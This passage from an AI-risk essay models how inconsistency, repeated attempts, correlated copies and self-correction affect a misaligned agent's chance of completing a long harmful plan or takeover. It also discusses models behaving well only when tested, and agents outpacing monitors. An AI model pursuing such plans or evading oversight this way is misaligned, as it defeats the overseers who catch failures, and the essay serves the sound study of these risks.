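Consistent behavior doesn't prove that an agent has a goal either. Grace's household robot would repeat the same movements every day without having tidiness as a goal. To distinguish the robot from an agent that wants a tidy house, an experimenter could hide the broom and see whether it looks for another way to clean. This test reveals more about goals than counting how often behavior changes, but it can't establish how long the agent will keep the goal.

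There may be no objective way to establish whether language models have lasting goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers two ways of finding goals, observing behavior and examining a model's internal states, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. If this is right, safety would depend on predicting what a model will do under particular conditions, whatever we call the cause.

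### Long plans and repeated attempts

The argument from instability is strongest where harm takes many steps. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of sticking to its plan at each step, its chance of completing 20 steps is

.9²⁰ ≈ .12

If it makes 20 attempts, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − .12)²⁰ ≈ .92

An agent that usually gives up can therefore be quite likely to succeed eventually. This does not hold for longer plans, as the next table shows.

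| Chance of persisting at each step | 20 steps, one attempt | 20 steps, at least one success in 20 attempts | 100 steps, one attempt | 100 steps, at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 92% | 0.003% | 0.05% |
| 95% | 36% | over 99% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 99% | 82% | over 99% | 37% | over 99% |

At 90 percent persistence, an agent would need about 26,000 attempts to have an even chance of completing a plan of 100 steps. Inconsistency is therefore a safeguard against long projects, which would presumably include taking over a government or a large company. But this safeguard weakens quickly as persistence rises. The chance of completing 100 steps in a single attempt is about 1 in 38,000 at 90 percent persistence and more than 1 in 3 at 99 percent. Training on long tasks is meant to produce this kind of improvement.

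These figures rest on several assumptions:

- persistence is equally likely at every step, and one step does not affect another;
- a single lapse ruins the attempt;
- the attempts are independent of one another;
- one success is enough to do the harm;
- a failed attempt costs nothing and alerts nobody.

The second is too pessimistic about agents that can correct themselves. Hägele and colleagues observe that random variation usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. Suppose an agent notices a lapse and returns to its plan 80 percent of the time, perhaps by rereading its notes. Its chance of getting through each step rises from 90 to 98 percent, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 12 to 67 percent. Correction is harder when an action can't be undone. The researchers made o4-mini's answers less random by averaging many of them, but an agent can't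 do this with an action such as sending an email, which takes effect the first time.

The last assumption matters most for preventing harm. If attempts happen one after another, and half of the failed ones alert someone who stops all the rest, the chance that the agent ever completes its 20 steps falls from 92 percent to about 22 percent. Inconsistent agents leave evidence of their failures, but it is useful only if someone notices it and acts before the next attempt.

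### Copies of one model

Attempts by copies of one model may not be independent. Consider 100 people who each have a 10 percent chance of committing a harmful act, where the harm happens only if at least 60 act together. About 10 would act on average. If they decide independently, the probability that 60 or more do so is

Σ C(100, k) × .1ᵏ × .9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 60 to k = 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 100. The answer is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴, which is zero for any practical purpose. Now replace the people with 100 identical copies of a model that all receive the same context and respond in the same way. If one context in ten leads to the harmful act, there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 act.

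Copies do not always respond alike, because software usually adds some randomness. If every context gave each copy an independent 10 percent chance of acting, the copies would be as unlikely as the people to reach 60. Their chance of reaching 60 therefore depends on whether the 10 percent comes from randomness within a context or from differences between contexts. In each row of this table, an average copy commits the act 10 percent of the time.

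| How the copies behave | Chance that at least 60 of 100 act together |
|---|---|
| In every context, each copy has a 10% chance | practically zero |
| In one context out of five, each has a 50% chance; otherwise none act | 0.6% |
| In one context out of seven, each has a 70% chance; otherwise none act | 14% |
| In one context out of ten, all act; otherwise none act | 10% |

The third case is more dangerous than the fourth because the dangerous context comes up more often, and when each copy has a 70 percent chance of acting, at least 60 almost always do. Copies don't have to be perfectly alike to act together. If a single act is enough to do the harm, though, similarity lowers the risk, because at least one of the 100 independent people is almost certain to act, while the perfectly matched copies have only a 10 percent chance of acting at all.

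In reality, people do not decide independently, since organizations such as companies and armies coordinate them. Copies of a model also rarely share exactly the same context, and their histories differ more the longer they work. Hägele and colleagues' main result suggests that the copies' mistakes will also differ. But the same researchers cite studies in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, even between different models. A company that uses one model to supervise another may therefore get less protection than it expects, because both could make the same mistake on the same occasion.

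### Differences between models and people

People partly choose their own situations, as a recovering alcoholic does by staying out of bars. A language model mostly responds to whatever its users and operators provide, although a model acting as an agent also shapes its context through its actions. A careful operator can therefore keep a model away from tasks that tend to go wrong, but an attacker can keep trying prompts until one produces a harmful answer. If one prompt in 1,000 does so, someone who tries 5,000 different prompts at random has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. For a model open to the public, this difference from people probably increases the danger.

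Developers can test a model far more thoroughly than anyone can test a person, and can retrain it if they dislike the results. This is the clearest safety advantage that models have over people. If 3,000 independent runs in one kind of context produce no harmful act, developers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate in that context is below about 1 in 1,000. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean about 1,000 harmful acts in a million uses, and the result applies only to contexts like those tested. Retraining may also teach a model to behave well only in tests, especially if it can recognize them.

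People can hold a grudge or pursue a plan for years. A model without stored notes starts every conversation afresh, so it cannot learn caution from a punishment it does not remember, but long plans are also harder for it to carry out. Giving an agent a file of notes removes much of this protection, because the agent can follow a written plan even if it does not remember making it. However, operators can read and delete the notes, a safeguard they would not have with human memory.

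Models work much faster than people. Twenty attempts at a complicated fraud might take one person several years, but agents could make them in an afternoon or all at once. In the calculation about repeated attempts, half of the failures led somebody to stop the rest, which is unrealistic if the next attempt starts before anybody has read the alarm. Automatic monitoring can also work fast, so speed does not always favor the agent, but precautions designed around human reaction times may come too late.

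Laws and institutions restrain people even when their characters do not. Grace observes that particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interests. Carlsmith describes how this works with the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has to weigh the money against her moral reluctance, the risk of getting caught and how content she is with her present life. One can put his factors into a simple inequality. She steals if

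pA − (1 − p)F − I > S

where p is the chance of success, A the value of the money to her, F how bad failure would be, I her reluctance to lie and steal, and S the value of staying in her job. With p = .5, A = 10, F = 10, I = 2 and S = 1, the left side is −2 and she stays honest. If failure cost her nothing, the left side would be 3 and she would steal.

A language model has no salary to lose and can't go to prison, so F may be low unless the model cares about retraining or shutdown. Its operator does face penalties and can restrict what the model can do, which lowers p. Laws can therefore work through the people responsible for a model, although these people may not know what it is doing. Threats of punishment work best on an agent that weighs consequences consistently and won't deter one that goes wrong at random, so in this respect instability makes a model harder to control.

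Carlsmith notes that much of the classic writing on AI risk focuses on the extreme case of a system so powerful that it could take over easily and in many ways. Then p is close to 1, and the consequences of failure hardly matter. The system could also choose the route it objected to least, so the term I would be small too. The inequality reduces to A > S, which even a slight preference for having power would satisfy. No human has ever been in that position, since even dictators depend on people who can refuse, desert or overthrow them. The human record of surviving inconsistent and sometimes malicious people comes from a world in which nobody was that much stronger than everyone else.
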